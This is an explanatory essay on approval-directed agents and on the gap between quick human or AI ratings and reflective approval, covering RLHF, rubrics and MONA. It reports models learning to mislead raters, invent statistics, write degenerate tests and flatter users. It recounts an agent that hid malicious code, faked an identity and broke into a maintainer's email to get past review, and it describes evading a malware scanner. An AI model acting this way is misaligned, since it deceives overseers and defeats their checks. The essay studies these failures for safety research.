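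Efficacy is the hope that an overseer with AI helpers can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as the helpers. A person with an AI is trivially as smart as the AI, so Christiano also required that the person and her helpers learn to evaluate explanations without an outside source to tell them when they are right. When the result of an action is easy to see, the overseer can let the agent act and then score the result. Efficacy matters for tasks that take years or whose success a person cannot recognize.

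Soundness means that A cannot learn to make proposals that are bad but immune to criticism, such as ones that distort the judgment of whoever views them. Overseers can find and fix some weaknesses by running the procedure, but a few failures would be too serious to allow even once. Christiano had earlier recommended a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that would filter what A and B said to the overseer. He withdrew the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

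All three hopes concern an overseer who has helpers and time to listen to them. The first large experiments gave her neither.

### From hours to seconds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, and each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

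A learned approval model supplied the other scores. It gave each clip a total score, r₁ or r₂, and the researchers adjusted it until its predictions matched the contractors' choices as well as possible, using the formula

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two clips have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73 per cent chance. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. As the agent learned to earn high predicted scores, people kept comparing new clips, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the model. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

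The researchers trained several versions of the approval model and showed people the pairs of clips on which the versions disagreed most. They chose these pairs to make each answer more informative, but in some tasks this made the results worse.

Five seconds is enough to judge a robot's backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot lands on its feet. Five seconds is also enough to read a message like "All sorted for Thursday", but not to check whether it is true.

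### How long raters take now

People who rate language models' answers take longer than the contractors of 2017 did, but seldom as long as Hugh at his desk. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that rating each pair of answers took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute on average, and explaining their reasoning aloud added about five minutes.

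Harder questions take more time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters needed about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages as well took only 36 seconds more, probably because the raters had already done most of the reading and thinking. The professional raters in *Cheems* (2025) could use any tools to check facts, and ranked about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one set every twelve minutes.

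The longest judgments come from testing models rather than training them. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, still far less than the average of seven hours an expert needed to do the task.

### Models as raters

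Liu and colleagues used 26 million pairs of answers to train their approval models. Judging them all by hand, at one minute each, would have taken more than 200 working years. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project for about nine months, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2 per cent of the total. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. Approval models trained on these labels then helped sort the remaining millions without human supervision.

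To check the method, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs in different ways. The original annotators had used search engines and language models but made the final decisions themselves. The table shows how often each set of new labels matched the annotators' decisions.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
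| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The second row roughly shows how much assistance matters. People without language models disagreed with people who had them on about one in five objective questions, though some of that disagreement would remain if everyone had the same tools. The last row may overstate how well the method works, since the examples came from the same collection of human labels.

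According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases when a program can check the answer. For other tasks, the model in training now grades its own answers, replacing a separate approval model trained on large numbers of human ratings. Training improves its answering and grading together. The developers say that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and gives highly robust scores, because the model can reason about what it grades. But an agent that grades itself may also repeat its own mistakes. If it has not learned that a booking form is only a request, it may write the false message to Hugh and then give that message full marks.

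AI graders now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's experimental grader chose the same piece of work as a human expert 66 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's model Gemma-4-31B judged whether medical answers met certain criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with physicians was 0.698, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672.

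These results measure V, the rating people actually give, and provide little evidence about V*. A grader that perfectly imitates hurried physicians will also repeat the mistakes they make in haste. *MeditronFO* also compared Gemma with GPT-4.1, an older grader. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single question and stricter on general ones, so no single correction could make their scores agree. The choice of grader can therefore change which action scores highest.

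### Written rubrics

DeepSeek's grader works with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. So does the language model that, in Kimi's description of its K2 model, judges simulated agents and selects the best runs for training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula. If an answer gets the score sₖ on criterion k, and the criterion has weight wₖ, then

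reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

Suppose a rubric for messages to Hugh gives 0.4 for answering his question, 0.2 for being brief and 0.4 for naming a day. "All sorted for Thursday" gets 1.0. "Requested, not yet confirmed" answers the question briefly but names no day, so it gets 0.6. The rubric has the same weakness as the goal-directed assistant that lied to the dispatcher, because anything left out of the rubric doesn't affect the score. Even with a criterion for truth, the grader would have to find out whether the plumber had confirmed.

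Writing a separate rubric for each task takes a lot of expert time, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls prohibitive. It also warns that rubrics written by models may look well made but have little connection to the facts of a task or the ways it can go wrong. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested rubric scoring against direct comparison, using answers whose order of quality its designers had fixed in advance. Direct comparison recovered that order better for both people and AI graders. The AI graders also agreed more with people when both made comparisons. GPT-5.4's rankings had a correlation of 0.375 with human rankings when both used comparisons and 0.200 when both used rubrics, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

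### What the collected score leaves out

Neither raters nor rubrics cover unusual actions well. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those an annotator could not decide on. This gives cleaner data, but the hard cases may be the ones Hugh would want to think about longest. Random sampling can also miss rare actions. If an agent does something terrible five times in 10,000 actions, a 1 per cent sample misses all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. The approval model then has to score such actions based on examples of ordinary ones.

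The table compares the rating in Christiano's 2014 design with the ratings that developers collect.

| | Hugh's reflective approval | Actual approval | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few hours or more for every action | Usually between ten seconds and twelve minutes | Checks that take longer, such as waiting for the plumber to ring back |
| Information | Everything the agent knows | Usually the request and the finished answers | Facts that only the agent has, such as the unanswered booking form |
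| Assistance | Computers and a staff of assistants | Search engines and language models, or nothing | Mistakes that help would reveal; people without language models disagreed with assisted annotators on 19% of objective pairs in the test by Liu and colleagues |
| Coverage of unusual actions | Every action the agent considers | A sample, sometimes without the hard cases | Ratings of rare actions, including rare disasters |
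| Fidelity of the learned model | An accurate prediction of Hugh's considered view | A model's estimate of quick human ratings | Agreement even with those ratings; the grader tested by Patwardhan and colleagues differed from experts 34% of the time |

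## How an agent can exploit the difference within one step

People who rate an agent's actions in a few minutes make mistakes, and so do the models that stand in for them. An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest rating, and a very high rating is partly a sign that the rater has overrated the action. So even if ratings are too low as often as they are too high, the mistakes don't cancel out as they would if the agent chose its actions at random.

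Actual approval is reflective approval plus the approval error:

V(a) = V*(a) + e(a).

An action can therefore come top because it is good or because the rater overrates it, and usually it has some of both.

### Choosing the highest rating

Suppose Arthur drafts 100 messages to Hugh and sends the one with the highest V. Suppose also that V* follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. The errors follow the same distribution and are unrelated to how good each message is.

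If Arthur could see V*, it would send the best message, whose V* averages 2.51. Because it sees only V, it sends a message whose V* averages 1.77. The average error over all 100 messages is 0, but the error in the sent message's rating also averages 1.77, so Hugh gets a message that is about half as good as its rating.

How much of a high rating is real depends on how widely the errors vary. If V* has a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of t, then

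E[V* | V] = V × s² / (s² + t²).

Because s and t are equal, half of the rating reflects actual quality, on average. If the errors varied only a third as much as quality does, the share would be nine tenths. In both cases, Arthur does better by drafting more messages. With 1,000 drafts, the average V* of the one it sends rises from 1.77 to 2.29. Errors of this kind make search less effective, but they never make more search harmful.

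A few very large errors can. Suppose each draft now has a 1 per cent chance of being a trap, a message that Hugh rates 6 but would rate −3 on reflection. The other drafts are as before.

| Drafts | Chance that at least one is a trap | Average V of the message Arthur sends | Average V* of that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.54 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 5.10 | −1.25 |
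| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −2.93 |

With 10 drafts there is usually no trap, and the best-rated ordinary message has an average V* of 1.09. The overall average is

0.904 × 1.09 + 0.096 × (−3) ≈ 0.70.

With 100 drafts, the best-rated ordinary message is better, at 1.77, but Arthur seldom sends it:

0.366 × 1.77 + 0.634 × (−3) ≈ −1.25.

As Arthur writes more drafts, the best ordinary message improves slowly, but the chance that one of the drafts is a trap rises quickly. If one is, Arthur nearly always picks it, because only about one ordinary message in 90,000 gets a rating above 6. Hugh is best off if Arthur stops at about nine drafts. The ratings don't show this, because the average V doubles between 10 and 100 drafts while V* falls below zero.

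In training, unlike in this example, the list of candidates changes. An agent that gets a high rating for a trap becomes more likely to produce similar actions, so the share of traps rises above 1 per cent. But if the overseer finds out about a trap, they can start rating it −3, and training then makes it rarer. Whether the overseer ever finds out depends on why the rating was wrong.

### Haste, missing knowledge and the learned model

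Two intermediate ratings help to separate the causes. Let H(a) be the rating a person gives in the time allowed, and K(a) the rating the same person would give with plenty of time but no further information. Then

V(a) − V*(a) = [V(a) − H(a)] + [H(a) − K(a)] + [K(a) − V*(a)].

The first bracket is the learned model's error in predicting the person, the second is the error from haste, and the third is the error from missing knowledge. Suppose a learned model predicts an approval of 0.97 for the message "All sorted for Thursday", and a hurried person gives it 0.95. With an hour to spare but only the message to look at, the same person notices that it is oddly short of detail and gives it 0.85. Anyone who can see the unanswered booking form gives it 0.3. The total error is 0.67, of which 0.02 comes from the model, 0.10 from haste and 0.55 from missing knowledge.

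An agent could exploit an overseer's haste. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's mouse movements as they compared pairs of answers, and found that they tend to skip the later part of an answer, especially the one they reject. An agent could therefore open a long report with good news and put "the plumber has not replied" in the last line. The report would be accurate, but a careful reader would mark it down for burying the most important fact.

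Some of the variation in quick ratings is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again three days later. They preferred the same answer again 74 per cent of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59 per cent of the time if they had called it slightly better. An agent cannot exploit changes in a rater's mood that it cannot predict, and a developer who collects enough ratings can average them out. Averaging does not reduce the error from skipping the last line, because most raters skip it.

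An agent can leave out or misstate something that it knows and the overseer has no way to look up. More time does not help the overseer with this missing knowledge. If the agent tells Hugh, the overseer, "All sorted for Thursday", he cannot learn whether the plumber answered by studying the message for longer. He needs the booking form, a phone, or perhaps a simulation of what happens on Thursday.

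The learned model can also overrate actions that no person would. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an approval model on upvotes from a question-and-answer site. The language model trained on its scores wrote longer and worse answers. This padding is a fairly mild exploit, since anyone who reads the answers can see what has gone wrong and reject them. Wen and colleagues worry more about answers that fool both the learned model and people.

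### An overseer who knows more than the agent

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this problem can remain even if Hugh is cleverer than Arthur, and describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. The overseer's rating has to be an efficient estimate of an action's value relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict, from what it knows, which actions the overseer overrates. If it can, it gets a higher rating by choosing one of them.

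A senior accountant who reviews a junior clerk's books knows far more about accounting than the clerk does, but only the clerk knows that one invoice is for a delivery that never arrived. If the clerk's bonus depends on the accountant's opinion of the books, the clerk can gain by hiding this.

The overseer may miss an argument even when he has all the facts. Suppose Arthur writes a program with two functions that each work correctly, then discovers that they corrupt the customer records if they run in the same second. Hugh is the better programmer and has read both functions, but he never thinks of running them together. He would see the problem at once if Arthur mentioned it, but Arthur has no reason to, because its rating comes from Hugh, who hasn't noticed the problem.

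Arthur also has the easier job, because he needs only one bad program that gets past Hugh, while Hugh has to think of the right objection to whichever program he sees. If Hugh has an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each flaw and Arthur can choose among 500 flawed programs, the chance that at least one would get past Hugh is over 99 per cent. Arthur still has to know, or learn through training, which one it is. An overseer can therefore know far more than the agent overall and still fall short of Christiano's standard, which requires the overseer to know everything the agent knows.

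### Actions that distort the judgment of whoever sees them

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano raised a worse possibility than Hugh overlooking something: an agent trained on real ratings may learn to choose actions such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". The distortion works only when a person looks at the action. But the agent has to choose before it knows whether anyone will look, so training would favour distorting actions in unreviewed cases too. Christiano wrote that some AI safety researchers considered this problem a deal-breaker.

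The Arbital essay that set out his 2015 protocol divided such attacks into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Deception is recoverable because program B or another helper can rebut it, and the overseer can change her mind. The attack is unrecoverable if A threatens her, or takes over her computer so that it registers approval before B can object, because no rebuttal comes in time. His main proposed protection was that the overseer would have dealt with many slightly weaker systems before A, and could consult others as strong as A while deciding. He said it was unclear how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

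Would a longer reflection protect Hugh, or would it only expose him for longer? Suppose a proposal contains a flaw and also a persuasive but false argument for overlooking it. At any moment Hugh may spot the flaw, and then the argument no longer works on him. Or the argument may win him over, and then he stops looking. If he spots the flaw at a rate of f per hour and the argument wins him over at a rate of g per hour, the chance that it has done so within t hours is

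g / (f + g) × (1 − exp(−(f + g)t)).

With f at 0.3 and g at 0.1, after three hours there is a 52 per cent chance that he has found the flaw, a 17 per cent chance that the argument has persuaded him, and a 30 per cent chance that he is still undecided. After twelve hours the figures are 74, 25 and 1 per cent.

Whether the extra nine hours help depends on what Hugh does when he is undecided. If he approves, longer reflection lowers his chance of wrongly approving from 48 to 26 per cent. If he refuses, it raises that chance from 17 to 25 per cent. A cautious overseer is therefore safer looking only briefly at a manipulative proposal, though he will also turn down good proposals that he had no time to understand. As the time grows, both policies approach the same chance of wrong approval, g / (f + g), which is 25 per cent here. An agent that learns from Hugh's approval will come to favour proposals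 for which that fraction is high.

If the message distorts Hugh's judgment as soon as he reads it, reflection won't help, because he will reflect with that distorted judgment whether he takes three hours or three years. This is also a problem for the definition of approval error. The reflective Hugh reads the same message as the hurried one, and it may mislead both equally, in which case V and V* agree and the error is zero. To count such a case as an error, the designers have to specify a reflection process that the message cannot influence. For example, Hugh might hear about the action from someone else, or decide together with people who have not read the message.

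### Quick and careful judgments of the same work

The best test of these ideas is to collect both a quick and a more careful rating of the same outputs. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 for outputs from before and after RLHF, with people as the quick raters. Their three rewards correspond closely to the ratings above: an easily obtained score used in training, a judgment made by a person with limited time, and the correct answer as established by people without a time limit.

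The study used two tasks. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people without time limits had settled which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests. The time-limited raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. These raters earned more for correct judgments. None of them saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

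For the questions, the researchers trained on two approval models. They built one from ratings by people who had no time limit and the other from votes on a public website that compares chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. This crude score predicted the students' verdicts almost as well as the students predicted one another's.

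| Task and training score | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

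Correctness barely improved on either task, so nearly all of the extra approval was approval error. In the top row, the raters' error rate after training was above 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The raters worked diligently, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds rather than 540). When the researchers trained the models on the correct answers instead of the easily obtained scores, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the score rewarded rather than RLHF itself.

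Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might cite irrelevant evidence, or begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently, invented statistics that people believed, and picked misleading passages from the text. The models' programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students gave up on following them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. Its predecessor had failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58 per cent of the full set.

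This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce single-step exploitation without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is today. The models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the two-test reward left an obvious gap that programs could exploit. The researchers also did not give the same raters an extra hour, so the results do not separate the effect of haste from that of lack of skill. However, the approval model built from unhurried ratings led to about as much deception as the one built from public votes.

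*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure of quality. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers got the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48 per cent. In a marketplace test, all four misleading habits that the researchers counted became much more frequent. One was paltering, which means deceiving people with true statements. Paltering can help an agent win approval from raters who check facts but do not ask what an answer has left out.

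*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, covers larger and newer models. In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents fix real bugs in public software projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on each fix. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 proposed changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

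The maintainers rejected 32 per cent of human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted. METR adjusted for this inconsistency, which reduced the difference from 35 points to 24. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the fault. The quick score came from software rather than a hurried person. The study measured the size of the error but did not show that the agents had learned to exploit it. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work.

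### When users were the raters

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same difference among the public. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and flag those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

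In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. An approval model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The automated tool made most of the careful judgments in this study, so they are not quite the users' own reflective approval. But in a few cases users did reflect on what they had approved. Some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, and later said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, in which case reflection might not change them.

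The best-known failure of this kind was the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

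Before the launch, OpenAI had a quick judgment of the new model and a slower one. A small group of users tried the model and liked it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers, who had spent much longer with it, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' judgment, finished the release on 25 April, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

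In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may well enjoy one flattering reply, and a thumbs-up records that accurately, but after a month of such replies the same person may want something else. OpenAI published no figures comparing the two judgments, and because it had changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the damage the thumbs-up data did. But the episode shows how the error can get past a company's checks when most of those checks also rely on quick approval.

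Christiano returned to the subject in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Field reports that AI systems are learning to game their grading as they become more complex, and that Christiano illustrated this with a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task, and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also quotes Christiano's warning in the lectures that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them. Christiano says they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

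In the GitHub case, an agent treated a reviewer's approval as an obstacle to get past. This took many steps, so it goes beyond single-step exploitation, and one incident is not enough to establish how common such behaviour is. The second warning is more relevant to single steps, because an agent that can tell what a particular evaluator wants has the knowledge it needs to find actions that this evaluator overrates.

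### Approving of the agent's thoughts

In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano proposed to fix this by making Arthur's internal decisions, such as which drafts to write or what to look up, approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not search for messages that Hugh overrates. Christiano wrote that actions that win reported approval but not real approval "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

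In the example with 100 drafts, this would change which drafts Arthur writes but not how he chooses among them. If approved ways of thinking produced a trap once in 10,000 drafts instead of once in 100, the average V* of the message Arthur sends would rise from −1.25 to about 1.73, close to the average with no traps.

A year later, *Abstract approval-direction* described two ways of scoring an internal decision. Designers can score it by V(a), the approval the agent's final action receives. Or they can give each internal decision i its own function, Vᵢ, which ranks the choices at that point by how much the overseer would approve of them.

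Suppose Arthur considers working out which of its claims Hugh never checks. This would help it write "All sorted for Thursday" and get 0.95 instead of 0.8. If the score is V(a), the idea raises Arthur's score by 0.15. If the score is Vᵢ, Hugh judges the idea itself and might give it 0.05.

Christiano preferred separate functions where designers could manage them, but he was not very worried about scoring by the final action. He argued that a flawed way of thinking could not easily lead to bad actions, because V would give those actions low scores. The argument is good if V means approval on reflection, as it did in that essay. It fails for the ratings that developers collect, because those ratings give high scores to the actions that cause trouble.

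However, separate functions are hard to build. Christiano noted that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of. An agent that takes thousands of internal steps for each message needs a judgment about every step, and these judgments can also be wrong. A step such as "list the messages Hugh has liked before" looks harmless, but it would be a sensible start for an agent trying either to please him or to fool him.

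Designers may also score by the final action without meaning to. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from an output's score to adjust the internal connections that produced it. Christiano suggested viewing this as a simple way to estimate each Vᵢ from V. If the estimate is too crude, the internal parts learn whatever raises V.

Checking for approval also leads to a regress, because Arthur has to do another calculation to decide whether Hugh would approve of the first, and then has to decide whether Hugh would approve of that one too. Christiano accepted that it makes no sense for an agent to be approval-directed at every level. A program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is the next instruction, whatever Hugh might think. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed agents are in the same position, since they do not consult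 their goals before each instruction either. At the lowest level, both kinds of agent rely on routines that a programmer or a training process selected because they tend to work.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but if a training process selects the routines by their results, they may still come to exploit Hugh's errors even though Arthur never decides to. In the same 2014 essay, Christiano warned against searching for capable agents as if they were black boxes, because the designer could not control what went on inside them. Such an agent might do well on reported approval in tests and pursue something else afterwards. He considered this kind of search unlikely, except for building components. Training a large network on ratings of its final answers resembles such a search in many ways.

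In his 2015 essay, he asked whether existing training methods could produce manipulative behaviour, or whether it would arise only from explicit reasoning about how to get a high score. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning is unnecessary. Their models gave no sign of planning to deceive anyone, and training had strengthened whatever behaviour raised the score. They also tested a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on theirs. A rule against searching for Hugh's mistakes would not have prevented this behaviour, because the search took place in the training process and not in the agent's thoughts.

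Richard Ngo raised a related doubt in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). For a myopic agent to be useful, its overseer has to rate each action by its long-term effects, and an agent trying to predict those ratings will probably benefit from thinking about long-term effects too. If the ratings accurately forecast the total reward an agent would go on to collect under ordinary training, myopic and ordinary training favour the same actions. Ngo concluded that training an agent on one step at a time gives little reason to expect short-sighted thinking.

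The two methods give different results when the overseer's forecast differs from the reward the agent would collect, as with the programming agent's trivial tests. But Ngo's point about thinking still holds. An agent trained on one step at a time may have learned enough about Hugh to send him a false message that he will like.

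## Tests with perfect, noisy and learned approval

Ngo's doubt about myopic training concerns how an agent thinks, but the available experiments measure its behavior. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a form of myopic training, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using approval of varying quality. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they turned into something trainable and measurable.

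### Adding a forecast to the reward

MONA trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r(a) + F(a),

where r(a) is the reward that a earns immediately and F(a) is the overseer's forecast of how much a improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum is the actual approval V(a) of one step.

Suppose Arthur can phone the plumber or wait for the tap to stop dripping. Neither repairs anything at once, and the call takes a few minutes, so r is −0.02 for calling and 0 for waiting. Hugh expects the plumber to fix the tap, so F is 0.8 for calling and 0.1 for waiting. Calling therefore has the higher r + F, at 0.78 compared with 0.1 for waiting. Arthur learns to plan for Friday, although the training never credits the call with anything that happens that day.

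The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to, because a rating based on results would bring later rewards back into training. The overseer faces few other restrictions. Training can wait for slow ratings, so an overseer could commission a research project to judge one kind of action. MONA therefore allows something close to Christiano's reflective approval, if someone funds the work.

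MONA's developers also consider it close to RLHF. People usually rate a chatbot's replies one at a time, and training reinforces each reply according to its own rating, so RLHF is already roughly myopic training on human approval. MONA also allows limited training on rewards from the environment, such as whether a program runs. For its developers, the safety lesson is to keep this step-by-step feature of RLHF instead of rewarding agents for the results of long tasks. However, MONA would not have prevented the problem in the study by Wen and colleagues, where RLHF unintentionally made models' wrong answers more convincing, because each answer was a single step.

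### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives that MONA creates. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward used to train that action.

In ordinary training every later reward counts, so these paths run through every later situation. In MONA only r(a) and F(a) count, and neither depends on what the agent does next. No path to a counted reward passes through a later situation or reward, so the agent has no incentive to control them. But a path does lead from the action to the overseer's present approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think the action will turn out well, whether or not it will. If Hugh rates messages on sight,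 "All sorted for Thursday" still gets a higher rating than the honest message.

An overseer might ask the agent to explain each action before rating it. The explanation could reveal something only the agent knows, such as the unanswered booking form. But it also lets the agent argue for the action, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that explanations can make single-step exploitation more likely.

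Under MONA, the overseer can avoid rewarding a multi-step hack without recognizing it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent assigned to make money online starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks in advance that compression is useful. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

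The theorem describes what the training rewards but does not guarantee how the agent behaves. The first step of a hack might get a high rating for other reasons, and the agent would then take that step and be in a position to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, since few long deceptions begin with a series of steps that all look good on their own.

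Two further results concern how capable such an agent can be. Suppose F(a) measures how much reward an expert would collect if she took over after action a. The agent can then always copy the expert's next action, and will do something else only if the expected reward is higher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, on average, the agent collects at least as much reward as the expert. If F(a) instead measures how much reward the best possible policy would collect after a, MONA finds a policy that is equally good.

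"Best" here means the policy that collects the most reward. If the reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and an agent trained on a perfect forecast of that policy's reward would learn to exploit it too. MONA is safe only to the extent that the forecast reflects what the overseer wants. V has to meet the same condition to be a good substitute for V*.

### An agent that writes its own tests

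In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests, checking that each had a valid input and a correct expected output, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure true quality, the researchers ran the programs on better tests that were not used in training.

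The agents were already so good at these problems that training could hardly improve them, so the researchers told them to act as bad programmers. Ordinary training and MONA used the same ratings and differed only in whether the program's score also reinforced how the agent had written its tests.

In ten runs of each method, the agents trained in the ordinary way got higher observed scores during training than the MONA agents but did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agents wrote better programs, so a developer who saw only the observed scores would have picked the wrong method.

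In one problem, agents had to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, an ordinary agent's tests all used single words, except for one empty text. A MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a text made only of spaces. In a sorting problem, after about 500 steps, an ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on ten identical tests and a program that always gave the same answer.

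The grader had no objection to the repeated test, because it was valid and correct. In fact its scoring slightly favoured easy tests. A test got 1 point if both its input and its expected output were right and 0.3 if only one was. Suppose an agent writes ten varied tests and makes a mistake in one expected output. Its average is 0.93, while ten copies of an easy test get 1. Suppose also that its program passes eight of the varied tests but all of the easy ones. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score, so, leaving out the length penalty, ordinary training compares

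- easy tests: 0.1 × 1 + 1 = 1.1
- varied tests: 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.8 = 0.893

When a MONA agent writes its tests, only the first terms count, 0.1 and 0.093. The easy tests still score higher, but the advantage is about thirty times smaller. MONA agents got no reward for covering the problem. They seem to have written varied tests because they did so from the start and little in their training pushed them to stop. A grader that checked coverage would have rewarded them for improving it.

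This is encouraging about quick approval in one respect, because MONA did better than ordinary training even though the grader was a small language model with a known blind spot, far from a reflective Hugh. But the benefit of exploiting that blind spot came mainly at the next step.

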